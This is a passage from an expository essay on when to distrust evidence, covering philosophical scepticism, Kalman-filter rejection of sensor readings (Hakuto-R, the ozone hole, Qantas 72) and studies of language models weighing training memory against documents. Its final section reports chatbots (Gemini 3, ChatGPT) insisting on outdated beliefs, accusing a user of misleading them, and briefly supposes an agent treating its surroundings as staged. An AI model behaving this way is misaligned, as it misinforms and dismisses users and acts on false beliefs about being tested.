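2. To know anything about the world from their present experience, they would have to be in a position to know this.
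3. So they cannot know anything about the world from their present experience.

The first premise is plausible because a deceived person would have exactly the same experiences as someone who is not deceived. The second relies on closure, the principle behind the dogmatism paradox. If a woman knows she is looking at a real hand, she can deduce that the hand is not an illusion produced by a demon.

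Pryor points out that closure does not support the dreaming argument in the same way, since someone can dream that it is raining while it really is raining. He also thinks the demon argument is weaker against justified belief than against knowledge. Even if nobody can know that there is no demon, it may be reasonable to assume there is none without evidence to the contrary. But the self-defeat argument does not answer the demon argument, because a sceptic can suppose that a demon is possible without observing anything.

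### Moore's hands

The British philosopher G. E. Moore replied that he was more certain that he had a hand than of any premise a sceptic could use. The demon argument shows that its two premises and Moore's claim to know he has a hand cannot all be true, and it is reasonable to give up whichever is least certain. Pryor agrees that rejecting a premise is more sensible than accepting the sceptic's conclusion, but notes that Moore did not explain which premise is false or why it seemed true.

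Moore also offered a proof that external objects exist. He said that here was one hand and here was another, so at least two such objects existed. Critics objected that he was begging the question, since anyone who doubts that external objects exist will also doubt that hands exist. Moore admitted that he could not prove he had hands, but insisted that he knew it.

In *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, Pryor distinguishes an argument's power to justify a belief from its power to persuade. A woman who spent the evening alone at home may know that she did not commit a burglary, even though nothing she says will convince the jury. Similarly, Moore's argument may give him a reason to believe in external objects without persuading a sceptic.

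Wright (2007), in *The perils of dogmatism*, thinks the proof has a deeper fault. On his view, Moore's experience supports the claim that there is a hand only given suitable background information, including that a material world exists. Suppose a passer-by sees a couple exchange rings in a church and infers that they are now married. She cannot then use the marriage to prove that they are not actors shooting a film, because what she saw was evidence of a marriage only if she could already rule out that they were acting.

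### Can an experience count against a perfect illusion?

Pryor calls his view dogmatism. He holds that when a woman seems to see a hand, the experience itself gives her a reason to believe that a hand is there. She does not first need a reason to believe that her eyes are working or that no demon is deceiving her. Other evidence, such as learning that the room is full of wax models, can still defeat her reason, so the name "dogmatism" is misleading. If Pryor is right, the sceptic is wrong to demand that people rule out deception before they trust what they see.

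White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, objects that this conflicts with probability theory. A perfect illusion predicts the same experience as the real thing, so having the experience cannot make the illusion less probable. *A Puzzle for Dogmatism* illustrates the problem with red and white tables in red or white light. Suppose that half of 1,000 tables are red, and that one table in ten, whatever its colour, stands in red light, which makes a white table look red:

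| | Number of tables | Looks red? | Share of all tables | Share of tables that look red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red table | 500 | Yes | 50% | 91% |
| White table in red light | 50 | Yes | 5% | 9% |
| White table in white light | 450 | No | 45% | 0% |

When a visitor sees that a table looks red, she should become more confident that it is red, but also more confident that it is a white table in red light. She has ruled out only a white table in white light. If the odds of a red table against a white table in red light were 10 to 1 before she looked, they are still 10 to 1.

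Jehle and Weatherson prove the general result:

**P(the appearance is not misleading | the appearance) ≤ P(the appearance is not misleading)**

The table's appearance is misleading if the table looks red but is not. This can happen only if the table looks red, so learning that it looks red can never make a misleading appearance less likely. The visitor also cannot end up more confident that the table is red than she was beforehand that its appearance would not mislead her. In the example, she starts 95% confident that it will not mislead her and ends up 91% confident that the table is red. White concludes that experience justifies a belief only if the person already has independent justification for rejecting such illusions. Wright (2012) notes in *Warrant transmission and entitlement* that someone who looks at her hands after a car crash may become more confident that she still has them.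 But she should become slightly less confident that she is not a handless brain in a vat receiving exactly this experience.

Defenders of dogmatism have two main replies. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* distinguishes having an experience from believing that one is having it, and argues that the two need not be equally good evidence. White's calculation concerns learning that the table looks red, whereas Pryor's claim is about the experience itself. *On having no reason* questions whether evidence must always change a probability. Someone new to a card game might give each outcome the same chance because she knows nothing about it, then learn from the rules that the chances really are equal. Her probabilities have not changed, but she now has a reason for them.

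White's arithmetic is correct, and the second reply does not remove the limit that the arithmetic puts on the visitor's confidence. But the arithmetic does not show where her initial confidence must come from. To judge whether the light is red, she can draw on past experience of rooms or look at the bulb. She has no such evidence about perfect illusions, so either it is reasonable to think them improbable without evidence or the sceptic is right.

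### Trust without evidence

Wright argues that it can be reasonable to accept some things without evidence. The dreaming argument shows only that nobody can acquire evidence that they are awake, not that they are wrong to assume it. He calls such an assumption a cornerstone, because without some warrant for it, people could not claim warrant for any belief in a whole area. Beliefs about the past, for example, depend on the assumption that the world did not begin today with fossils and false memories already in place.

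One of his reasons comes from Hans Reichenbach's work on induction, the practice of inferring general rules from observed cases. In Wright's example, Robinson Crusoe is starving and can find nothing to eat except strange fruit. He has no evidence that it is safe, but if it is edible, eating it will save him, and if it is poisonous, he will be no worse off than if he had starved. Likewise, if nature follows regular patterns, induction is the best way to make predictions, and if it does not, no other method will do better.

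Wright adds two restrictions. People must have no sufficient reason to think the assumption is false, so this argument does not permit trusting a gauge with a known fault. They must also be prepared to act on the assumption generally. A passenger who takes free accident insurance before a flight loses nothing if the plane lands safely, and her heirs benefit if it crashes. But she still boards the plane, so she has not accepted that it will crash.

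Crusoe's reasoning justifies eating the fruit, but it does not make the fruit any more likely to be safe. Wright admits that this argument allows someone to rely on induction while being as pessimistic about it as they like. *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* (Moretti and Wright 2022) discusses the related worry that a lack of evidence at the foundations will spread to the beliefs built on them. White's limit makes this worry more precise. Nobody can be more confident that a table is red than they already were that its appearance would not mislead them, and a good reason to act as if there were no illusion is not evidence of how probable an illusion is.

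### Brains that formed by chance

Some physicists have reached a sceptical conclusion from cosmology. In the nineteenth century Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe is mostly in equilibrium, a state of maximum disorder, and that the orderly part people observe arose as a random fluctuation. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) describes how Arthur Eddington extended the reasoning to smaller fluctuations, which are far more common than large ones. A very small fluctuation could produce a single brain that briefly has a coherent thought. Such a brain, which physicists now call a Boltzmann brain, could have detailed memories of a life that never happened.

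Carroll's *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) explains why cosmologists began to worry about Boltzmann brains. In 1998 astronomers found strong evidence that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If a constant energy of empty space causes this, the universe will become almost empty but never cool to absolute zero. If it also lasts long enough, chance collisions may assemble almost anything, including brains. Carroll roughly estimates that brains would form at a rate of about e^(−10⁶⁶) over a period of about e^(10¹²²), numbers so extreme that the choice of units makes no difference. Multiplying them gives about e^(10¹²²) brains, because the exponents add and 10⁶⁶ is negligible beside 10¹²². Boltzmann brains would therefore vastly outnumber people who evolved on planets.

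Larger fluctuations could produce a whole observatory with an astronomer in it, so someone who sees that he is not an isolated brain could still be a fluctuation. Carroll imagines a scientist who measures the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, then measures it again a moment later. He reasons that if the first reading had been a fluctuation, the radiation should have vanished. It is still there, so he concludes that he is an ordinary observer. His colleague replies that in such a universe, almost everyone who remembers making this check is also a fluctuation.

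Carroll's own solution resembles Democritus's complaint. If a physicist is a random fluctuation, her knowledge of physics formed by chance, and she has no reason to trust the theory that led her to think she is one. Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, because nobody can both accept them and have good reason to. He admits that one of them could be true, but recommends giving them a prior probability of zero or very close to it. A prior very close to zero is better, because no evidence could raise a prior of exactly zero.

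Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject them. That reasoning usually treats a person as randomly drawn from all observers. If nearly all observers were Boltzmann brains, an experience as orderly as ours would be extremely unlikely.

Carroll doubts that people should reason as if they were randomly chosen observers. In an example he discusses, from James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, there is a 50% chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If they existed, fewer than 1% of the solar system's intelligent inhabitants would be human. Someone who treated herself as a random inhabitant would therefore become over 99% sure that Jupiter was uninhabited without looking at it. Carroll thinks she should instead compare herself only with observers who have exactly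 her evidence, including her apparent memories. This avoids the absurd result about Jupiter but doesn't solve the problem of Boltzmann brains, because they could share all her evidence.

A self-undermining conclusion is a good reason to look for an error in the physics or in the counting of observers. Carroll lists several possible errors in the physics. The final state of empty space may be static, so that nothing in it fluctuates, or it may decay before any brains can form.

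The dispute also affects what a person should expect next. If she is a Boltzmann brain that survives a little longer, she should expect her surroundings to disintegrate. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate Algorithmic Idealism, on which each person is fundamentally a pattern of information that does not belong to any particular body. On this theory, a next experience is more probable the more simply a computer program could generate it from the present one. This makes an ordinary next moment much more likely than disintegration, however many Boltzmann brains there are. One defends the theory, while the other objects that its probabilities are not well defined, because the theory does not explain what a self is or how a self passes from one state to the next.

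### Bostrom's simulated ancestors

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from technology instead. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with vastly more advanced technology.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their evolutionary history.
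3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

In *Are you in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2016) makes clear that the argument assumes a suitable computer program could be conscious. The rest of the argument is mainly arithmetic. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand reaches the posthuman stage and runs a million simulations, each with as many people as an average civilisation's real history. There would then be 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one. Simulated people would be the large majority unless almost no civilisations reach that stage, or almost none of those that do run such simulations. Bostrom does not say which of these three claims is true.

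Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, separates the claim that almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated from the inference that each of us should think we probably are. The inference again treats a person as a random sample, so someone who rejects that reasoning about Jupiter has some reason to question it here.

The argument is less self-defeating than the one about Boltzmann brains. Bostrom's simulations are copies of real history, so what a simulated physicist learns from the computers in hers should be a rough guide to the world outside, although computers there might be quite different. Her memories would also record earlier events in the simulation, whereas a Boltzmann brain's memories record nothing. If she measures the melting point of simulated lead as 327.5 °C, she can expect the same result tomorrow. Like QT-1 with its meters, she could use her readings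 successfully even if she were wrong about what produces them.

### One false reading or all of them

Someone who says that a particular reading is false usually predicts something that other people can check. Someone who says that all readings are false often predicts nothing unusual:

| Claim | What it predicts | What to do differently |
|---|---|---|
| This thermometer reads three degrees too high | Other thermometers will disagree with it | Correct or replace it |
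| She is dreaming | She will wake up and find that the events left no trace | Very little, unless she can tell that she is dreaming |
| She is a Boltzmann brain | Her experience will break up almost at once | Nothing, since she has no time |
| A demon gives her perfectly consistent false experiences | Everything she would have expected anyway | Nothing |
| She lives in a flawless simulation of history | Everything she would have expected anyway | Nothing |

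Observation can support or undermine less perfect versions of these claims, because those versions make predictions. A careless demon would make mistakes, and a simulation might stop or show faults. The perfect versions have a likelihood ratio of 1 against the ordinary view of the world, so no observation will change the odds between them and that view.

A woman who thinks that the street in front of her is probably an illusion should still look before she crosses, because looking takes almost no effort and may save her life if the street is real. Learning that she lives in one of Bostrom's simulations would not permit her to treat other people carelessly either, because Bostrom assumes in his argument that simulated people are conscious.

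A doubt about all observation gives an agent no reason to reject one reading in favour of another. Suppose a speed camera records a driver at 80 kilometres an hour, but her speedometer showed 60. She may ask when the police last tested the camera. But if she dismisses the camera's reading because a demon might be deceiving everyone, she must dismiss her speedometer's reading too.

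## How do machines decide which sensor readings to discard?

A computer landing a spacecraft has only a fraction of a second to accept or discard a sensor reading, and it follows a rule that engineers wrote beforehand. Many of these rules build on a method that Rudolph Kalman published in 1960. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, report that NASA flew versions of this method on the Apollo spacecraft, more than a hundred Space Shuttle missions and many robotic missions, and never attributed a failure to it.

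### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter combines a prediction with a reading. Suppose a lander's computer keeps an estimate of its altitude. From the last estimate and the planned descent, it predicts the present altitude. The altimeter then takes a reading, z. The filter also needs to know how large the errors in each usually are, and it stores these as variances, a variance being the square of the typical error. Call the prediction's variance P and the reading's variance R. Then:

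**new estimate = prediction + K × (z − prediction), where K = P/(P + R)**

K is the fraction of the difference between the prediction and the altimeter reading by which the filter moves its estimate. K is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the reading, so the estimate moves almost all the way to the reading, and close to 0 when the prediction is much more certain.

For example, if the filter predicts 1,000 m with a typical error of 100 m, P is 10,000. If the altimeter has a typical error of 50 m, R is 2,500, and K is 10,000/12,500, or 0.8. A reading of 1,100 m then moves the estimate to 1,080 m.

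If the two errors are independent, the new estimate has a variance of (1 − K)²P + K²R, which is smallest when K = P/(P + R). The minimum is (1 − K)P, which is 2,000 here, or a typical error of about 45 m. This is smaller than the typical error of either the prediction or the altimeter. If both errors follow a bell curve, the calculation is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the prior.

### The rejection test

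An altimeter can also fail outright. If it reported 9,000 m by mistake, the filter in the example would move its estimate to 7,400 m. Engineers therefore usually add a test, which Carpenter and D'Souza call editing. The filter calculates a score for each reading before using it:

**score = (z − prediction)² ÷ (P + R)**

The score divides by P + R because the prediction (error variance P) and the reading (error variance R) can both be wrong, and the variances of independent errors add. If P and R are correct and the errors follow a bell curve, a filter that discards every reading scoring above 6.63 loses 1% of its good ones.

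Suppose the filter predicts 1,000 m and the altimeter, with its typical error of 50 m, reads 1,400 m. The result depends on the error that the filter assigns to its own prediction:

| | Prediction error of 100 m | Prediction error of 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| P + R | 10,000 + 2,500 = 12,500 | 90,000 + 2,500 = 92,500 |
| Score | 160,000/12,500 = 12.8 | 160,000/92,500 = about 1.7 |
| Result | Discards the reading | Accepts the reading |
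| New estimate | 1,000 m | About 1,389 m |

The altimeter and its reading are the same in both columns. The filter accepts the reading if it estimates its own prediction error at about 147 m or more, and otherwise discards it.

The test discards surprising readings, but most of the readings it discards may be good. Suppose an altimeter gives one faulty reading in a thousand, and the test catches every faulty reading but also discards 1% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 readings, it discards 100 faulty ones and 999 good ones, so about 91% of the discarded readings are good.

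Some tests check the conditions under which a reading was taken, not whether the reading is surprising. Carpenter and D'Souza describe filters that discard a radio measurement if the signal passed through too much atmosphere or if the Sun was too close to the line of sight. These conditions make a measurement unreliable whatever its value, so the filter is not rejecting it for contradicting the filter's own prediction.

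### How a filter comes to reject every correction

When a Kalman filter accepts a reading z, it reduces the variance of its estimate from P to (1 − K)P. The reduction does not depend on the value of z, so it is the same whether the reading agreed with the prediction or only just passed the test. If the filter's assumptions are wrong, its calculated error can keep shrinking while its actual error grows.

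Suppose a filter starts with the correct altitude and a typical error of 100 m, and takes a reading every second from the altimeter with the 50 m error. The filter's model of the descent is slightly wrong, and each second the lander ends up 1 m higher than the model implies. But the filter treats the model as perfect and adds nothing to P between readings. Leaving out random noise in the readings, the errors develop like this:

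| Readings taken | Error the filter calculates | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 m | 5 m |
| 100 | 5 m | 50 m |
| 257 | 3 m | 128 m |
| 400 | 3 m | 271 m |

The 258th reading differs from the prediction by 129 m and fails the test. So does every later reading, because the gap widens by another metre each second. The altimeter works perfectly throughout, but the filter can no longer use it to correct the estimate.

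Carpenter and D'Souza describe other ways this can happen. If the first estimate is poor, a very precise reading can make P shrink too much, because the filter uses a straight-line approximation that holds only for small errors. When several readings arrive together, the first may move the estimate so far that the others fail the test, so Carpenter and D'Souza recommend updating the estimate only after processing the whole group. Another common fault occurs when engineers feed the output of one filter into another. Successive outputs of the first filter share errors, but the second filter treats them as independent and becomes more confident each time the same mistake arrives.

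Engineers have several remedies:

- They can add a fixed amount, called process noise, to P before each reading, to allow for errors in the model. If the filter in the table added 25 each time, its actual error would settle at about 10 m and its calculated error at about 15 m, so it would go on accepting readings.
- They can make the filter respond less to each reading while its position is very uncertain, which they call underweighting. Whenever the Space Shuttle's position error exceeded 1,000 m, its filter used 1.2P + R in place of P + R. With a prediction error of 2,000 m and a sensor error of 50 m, this lowers K from about 0.999 to 0.83.
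- Operators can reset P to a larger value and keep the current estimate. In the first example, this could mean going from the left-hand column to the right-hand one.
- Operators can override the test. Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a setting for each type of measurement with three options, which are to apply the test, to reject all readings or to accept all of them.
- The spacecraft can keep a backup estimate of its path that does not use new readings. Operators can compare the filter with it or restart the filter from it. NASA (2020) recommends this too, in a technical bulletin.

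Resets and overrides help only if somebody notices the problem in time. They are also risky, because a filter that has to accept every reading will accept false ones too.

### The lander that stopped using its altimeter

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, the Tokyo company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but its software estimated that it had reached the surface when it was still about 5 km up. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell (ispace, 2023).

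As the lander crossed the rim of a crater on the way to its landing site, the ground below dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the sensor as a laser rangefinder and the crater as Atlas, and says the measurement was correct. But the reading differed from the software's estimate by more than the software allowed, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored its altitude data from then on.

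ispace had included this function for a good reason, which was to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke. But after completing a critical design review in February 2021, the company had changed the landing site, and its simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the new route. ispace attributed the failure to the software and to this gap in testing.

The company did not say whether the software used a Kalman filter, but a slightly looser rejection threshold probably would not have helped. With a prediction error of 300 m and a sensor error of 50 m, a jump of 3,000 m scores about 97, far above a threshold of 6.63. To accept the jump at that threshold, a filter would need to estimate the combined error at nearly 1,200 m. The software needed either a map that included the cliff or a much larger allowance for unexpected terrain.

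One surprising reading was weak evidence that the ground had dropped, because a broken sensor can also produce a jump. Later readings could have helped the software distinguish the two. If the rangefinder was still working, its readings would have decreased steadily as the lander descended, while staying above the estimate. A sensor that was stuck or producing random values would not have shown that pattern. The lander's not touching anything when the estimated altitude reached zero was further evidence against the estimate.

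### What NASA's software did with low ozone readings

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, so people asked why NASA had not reported the fall first. Time's *The Heat Is On* gave the popular answer, which was that NASA's scientists had missed the ozone hole for several years because they had programmed their computers to dismiss such low readings as suspicious.

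Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, wrote that the team's software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong but never discarded any data (one Dobson unit is a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick). Pukelsheim (1990) printed his letter in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983, and some of the satellite's roughly 50 million measurements a year were bound to be faulty. McPeters called the claim that the software had thrown data out a myth, and traced it to a television interview with a colleague who was not working on the ozone data at the time.

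The popular story is partly right, because NASA's ozone results did omit the flagged readings. NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the software relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, covering totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range. They write that this caused a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica for September and October 1983.

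But the team noticed that the number of flags rose suddenly in the readings for October 1983. They reached these readings only in the summer of 1984, because data processing was running about nine months late. They first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled this out. They then compared its readings with the only Antarctic ground measurements they had, which came from the South Pole. The station there had reported about 300 units, a normal value, where the satellite showed less than 180.

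The South Pole readings were wrong because the operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths of light, as the station's scientists reported in 1986. In October 1984 the station sent data directly to the NASA team, and these agreed with the satellite's readings. In December the team submitted a summary of the low readings to a conference in Prague the following August. Farman's paper came out between the submission and the conference.

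McPeters and his colleague Pawan Bhartia had an interest in defending their team, but the summary supports their account because they submitted it five months before Farman's paper appeared. Bhartia also told Hansen (2012), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, that the team was highly confident by December 1984 that the effect was real. According to McPeters, the hole first became deep enough to produce readings below 180 units in October 1983. If so, the flag cannot have hidden it for several years.

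Farman was less forgiving. In a British Library interview, quoted in a reader's comment below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he said that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data and that nobody was looking. The NASA scientists contradict his claim that nobody was looking, and they knew better than he did what happened inside their team. His complaint that NASA had not told people how much data it was setting aside is fairer. Other scientists could have learned from that number alone that something had changed, either in the satellite or over Antarctica.

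NASA also missed an earlier warning. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellite data could confirm ozone values of about 200 units at Halley Bay. That centre did not manage the ozone satellite, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone there contacted the team that did. Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often told the popular story himself, blames poor communication between researchers more than excessive faith in an algorithm.

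The NASA team was right to handle this kind of conflict by comparing the satellite's readings with those from a different instrument. But the false readings from the South Pole looked normal, so nobody had an obvious reason to check the wavelengths.

### The aircraft that acted on false readings

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet with three units measuring its motion and the air around it. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, for everything it measured. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

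The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, and the right response is to lower the nose. The computers' response would therefore have been correct if the reading had been genuine. The other two units were working normally, and their readings could have shown that the spikes were false. For instance, if three sensors read 2, 2 and 50 degrees, the average is 18 but the middle value is 2.

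The flight computers had an algorithm for handling false angle-of-attack data. The investigators called it generally very effective, in a passage reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. But it could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. The investigators knew of no other case in which this weakness had pitched an aircraft down, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

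### Which error costs more?

Discarding a good reading usually does very little harm. If an altimeter takes ten readings a second, a filter that discards 1% of them loses about six a minute, and each time another arrives a tenth of a second later. Accepting a false reading can do much more harm. The filter in the earlier example discarded about ten good readings for every faulty one, which is worthwhile if accepting a false reading does more than ten times as much harm as losing a good one.

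That comparison no longer holds when a filter discards every reading, as Hakuto-R's software did after the crater rim. The lander could have done without any single altitude reading, but it needed some of them to land. A filter should therefore count its rejections. If the prediction is accurate and the sensor is working, three rejections in a row should happen by chance only about one time in a million. A long run of rejections means the sensor has a lasting fault or the prediction is wrong, and the filter's own calculation of P cannot distinguish between the two.

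A rule that ignores brief jumps but reconsiders lasting ones would suit both accidents, since the false data on Flight 72 came in spikes, while the change in Hakuto-R's altitude was real and lasted. But a broken sensor can also stick at one false value, which is partly why aircraft have several. Waiting for more readings can also be dangerous. If the angle of attack on Flight 72 had really been too high, ignoring it for long could have killed everyone on board, so the designers could not just program the computers to ignore every sudden change.

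NASA's ozone team could wait with little risk. Announcing a false ozone hole would have embarrassed them, and checking took only a few months. Schmidt thinks that even without Farman, one of several groups would have reported the hole soon enough to have much the same effect on the 1987 treaty that limited ozone-destroying chemicals. The team had also kept the flagged readings, so after adding profiles for lower ozone levels, they could reprocess the same data and map the hole.

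## Do language models trust their training or the evidence in front of them?

Engineers write the rule that a navigation filter uses to discard a reading, so they can check the numbers behind each rejection. Nobody writes such a rule for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well in a huge body of text. The parameters come to hold many facts, which are the model's training memory. When someone uses the model, it also receives a context, which is the question plus any documents, search results or tool outputs supplied with it. Training memory and context sometimes disagree, as a filter's prediction can disagree with its altimeter.

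To test whether a language model trusts its training or a document, researchers first ask it a question without the document to find out what it answers from training memory. They then ask again with a document that gives a different answer, and count how often the model switches. In an example from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), Anthropic's model Claude names Gus Trikonis as the director of an obscure film. When the question follows a sentence falsely stating that David Nutter directed it, Claude names Nutter.

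The first step matters because a model can favour its memory over a document only if it remembers an answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models by giving them false sentences such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asking for the right answer. When the sentences were about who wrote a book, the smaller models almost never gave the true name. But several of those models could not name a single author correctly even without a false sentence, so their wrong answers are not evidence that they trust documents over memory.

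### Two studies with opposite results

In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues replaced the right answer to a question with a wrong one in passages that contained it. By Jeripity Venkata's account, the seven models they tested kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer. Their models switched to that answer about 96% of the time, and so kept the trained one at most about 4% of the time.

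Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the quality of the passages. Swapping one name leaves the rest of a passage unchanged, so an article about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" replaced by "Rome" may still mention the Seine, which gives a model that knows both cities a reason to suspect a mistake. A passage written from scratch to place the tower in Rome would contain no such clue.

The explanation is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it, and the two studies also used different models. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) making the same claim. All 31 models were more likely to give the false answer after the passage than after the single sentence, typically by 19 percentage points.

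But coherence may not be the whole reason. Fouilhé and colleagues also put a paragraph about plant cells, which has no bearing on capitals, between the false sentence and the question. In one of the Pythia models, a family that researchers often use for experiments, this raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. In some other models, the same paragraph reduced the probability of the false answer by up to 39 points.

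### What tips the balance

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films and books, and sorted the questions by how many people read the Wikipedia page on the subject. Each model received one confident false sentence. In one condition the sentence simply came before the question. In another, the model had already given its own answer, and the next message announced that a new source disagreed. A smaller test with 100 questions told the model to use its own knowledge, because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

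| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |

Once they had given an answer, most models were less likely to abandon famous facts than obscure ones. This is sensible, because a model has usually seen a famous fact many times in training and is more likely to have it right. A Kalman filter similarly gives less weight to a reading when its own prediction is precise. In a related test, Llama switched to the false answer 83% of the time when its original answer had been wrong and 57% of the time when it had been right.

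The effect of answering first is harder to justify, because stating an answer provides no new evidence that it is true. On famous subjects, Claude gave the false answer 99% of the time when the sentence came alone, but only 72% of the time after it had given its own answer. Some of the drop may have come from the warning that a new source disagreed, which was not included when the sentence came alone. DeepSeek's figures in the middle columns are low partly because it gave neither answer about a quarter of the time.

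Instructions made the largest difference. When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave its false answer almost every time. With the opposite instruction, GPT-5.5 almost never gave it. The models could therefore often recall the right answer even with the false sentence in the prompt. Without an instruction, it was unclear which source the user wanted them to use, and "who directed this film?" straight after a sentence about the director may look like a reading comprehension exercise.

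The wording of the question can matter almost as much. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question while keeping the same false sentence could change how often a model gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. Larger models generally relied more on memory. Seventeen of the 31 models also relied more on memory when asked about countries that people write about more often, but the largest model tested showed no such effect. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made one version of the Ministral models 41 points more likely to keep the true capital, but made the Qwen3 models 10 points less likely to do so. Testing one model with one wording is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

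The number of documents also matters. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2022 study in which models that received 50 to 100 passages gave a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. Following a hundred independent reports would be reasonable, but websites copy from one another, so the passages may share a fault. When passages contradict each other, models tend to prefer the one that matches what they learned in training.

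Models resist false documents more on some types of question than on others. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in ten languages. When a model knew the right answer and then read a false document, it kept the right answer 13.4% of the time on simple factual questions and 28.4% of the time on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The format may explain part of this difference, because the reasoning questions had only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, so a confused model could often give the right one by luck.

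Zhao and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the model was wrong and the document was right. On the factual questions, the models corrected themselves 81% of the time. When they were right and the document was false, they gave up their answer about 87% of the time. They thus showed hardly any ability to tell true documents from false ones. The models were mostly small or older, and the researchers switched off lengthy reasoning before answering in those capable of it.

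### What happens inside the model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each revising the result of the one before. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the intermediate result after each layer into a prediction of the next word, as if the model had stopped there. In every model family they examined, a clear preference for the true or the false capital appeared only in the second half of the layers.

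Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. A 2024 study that Jeripity Venkata cites found some heads that mainly bring up training memory and others that mainly pass on the context. But Fouilhé and colleagues point to later work in which heads swapped roles when the conflict changed slightly, so engineers cannot reliably make a model favour either source by adjusting a single head. None of these studies found a counterpart to the filter's P, a single number that engineers could read to see how confident the model is in its memory, and reset if it is wrong.

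### Disbelieving the news

Two well-known cases of chatbots disbelieving recent events are anecdotes, so they cannot show how often this happens. In one, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025 and told it that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove it and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's training data went only up to 2024 and that it had no internet access at first. Once it could look up the date, it accepted that Karpathy was right and apologised.

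Gemini was right that a user can invent evidence, but it started from the wrong prior. People use a language model for months or years after its training data end, so a model whose data stop in 2024 should expect the year to be 2025 or later even before anyone tells it the date. Karpathy's claim was ordinary, but Gemini treated it as very unlikely.

Search does not always remove a model's doubt about the present. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a February 2026 test in which Gemini 3 Pro was asked who led the American Department of War. The model found current news reports and, in its written reasoning, called them "alternate reality or satire", but it still gave the right name. The author says that it nearly always reaches a reasonable answer, after spending a lot of effort treating the present as a hypothetical scenario. The same mistake is more dangerous in an agent that acts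 on it, such as one that took the date 2026 as proof that its surroundings were staged.

In the second case, the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. A few hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots why this had happened, using the free versions that most people use, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The search service Perplexity also denied it. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake, and that ChatGPT blamed the user's supposed confusion on things like sensational headlines and misinformation on social media.

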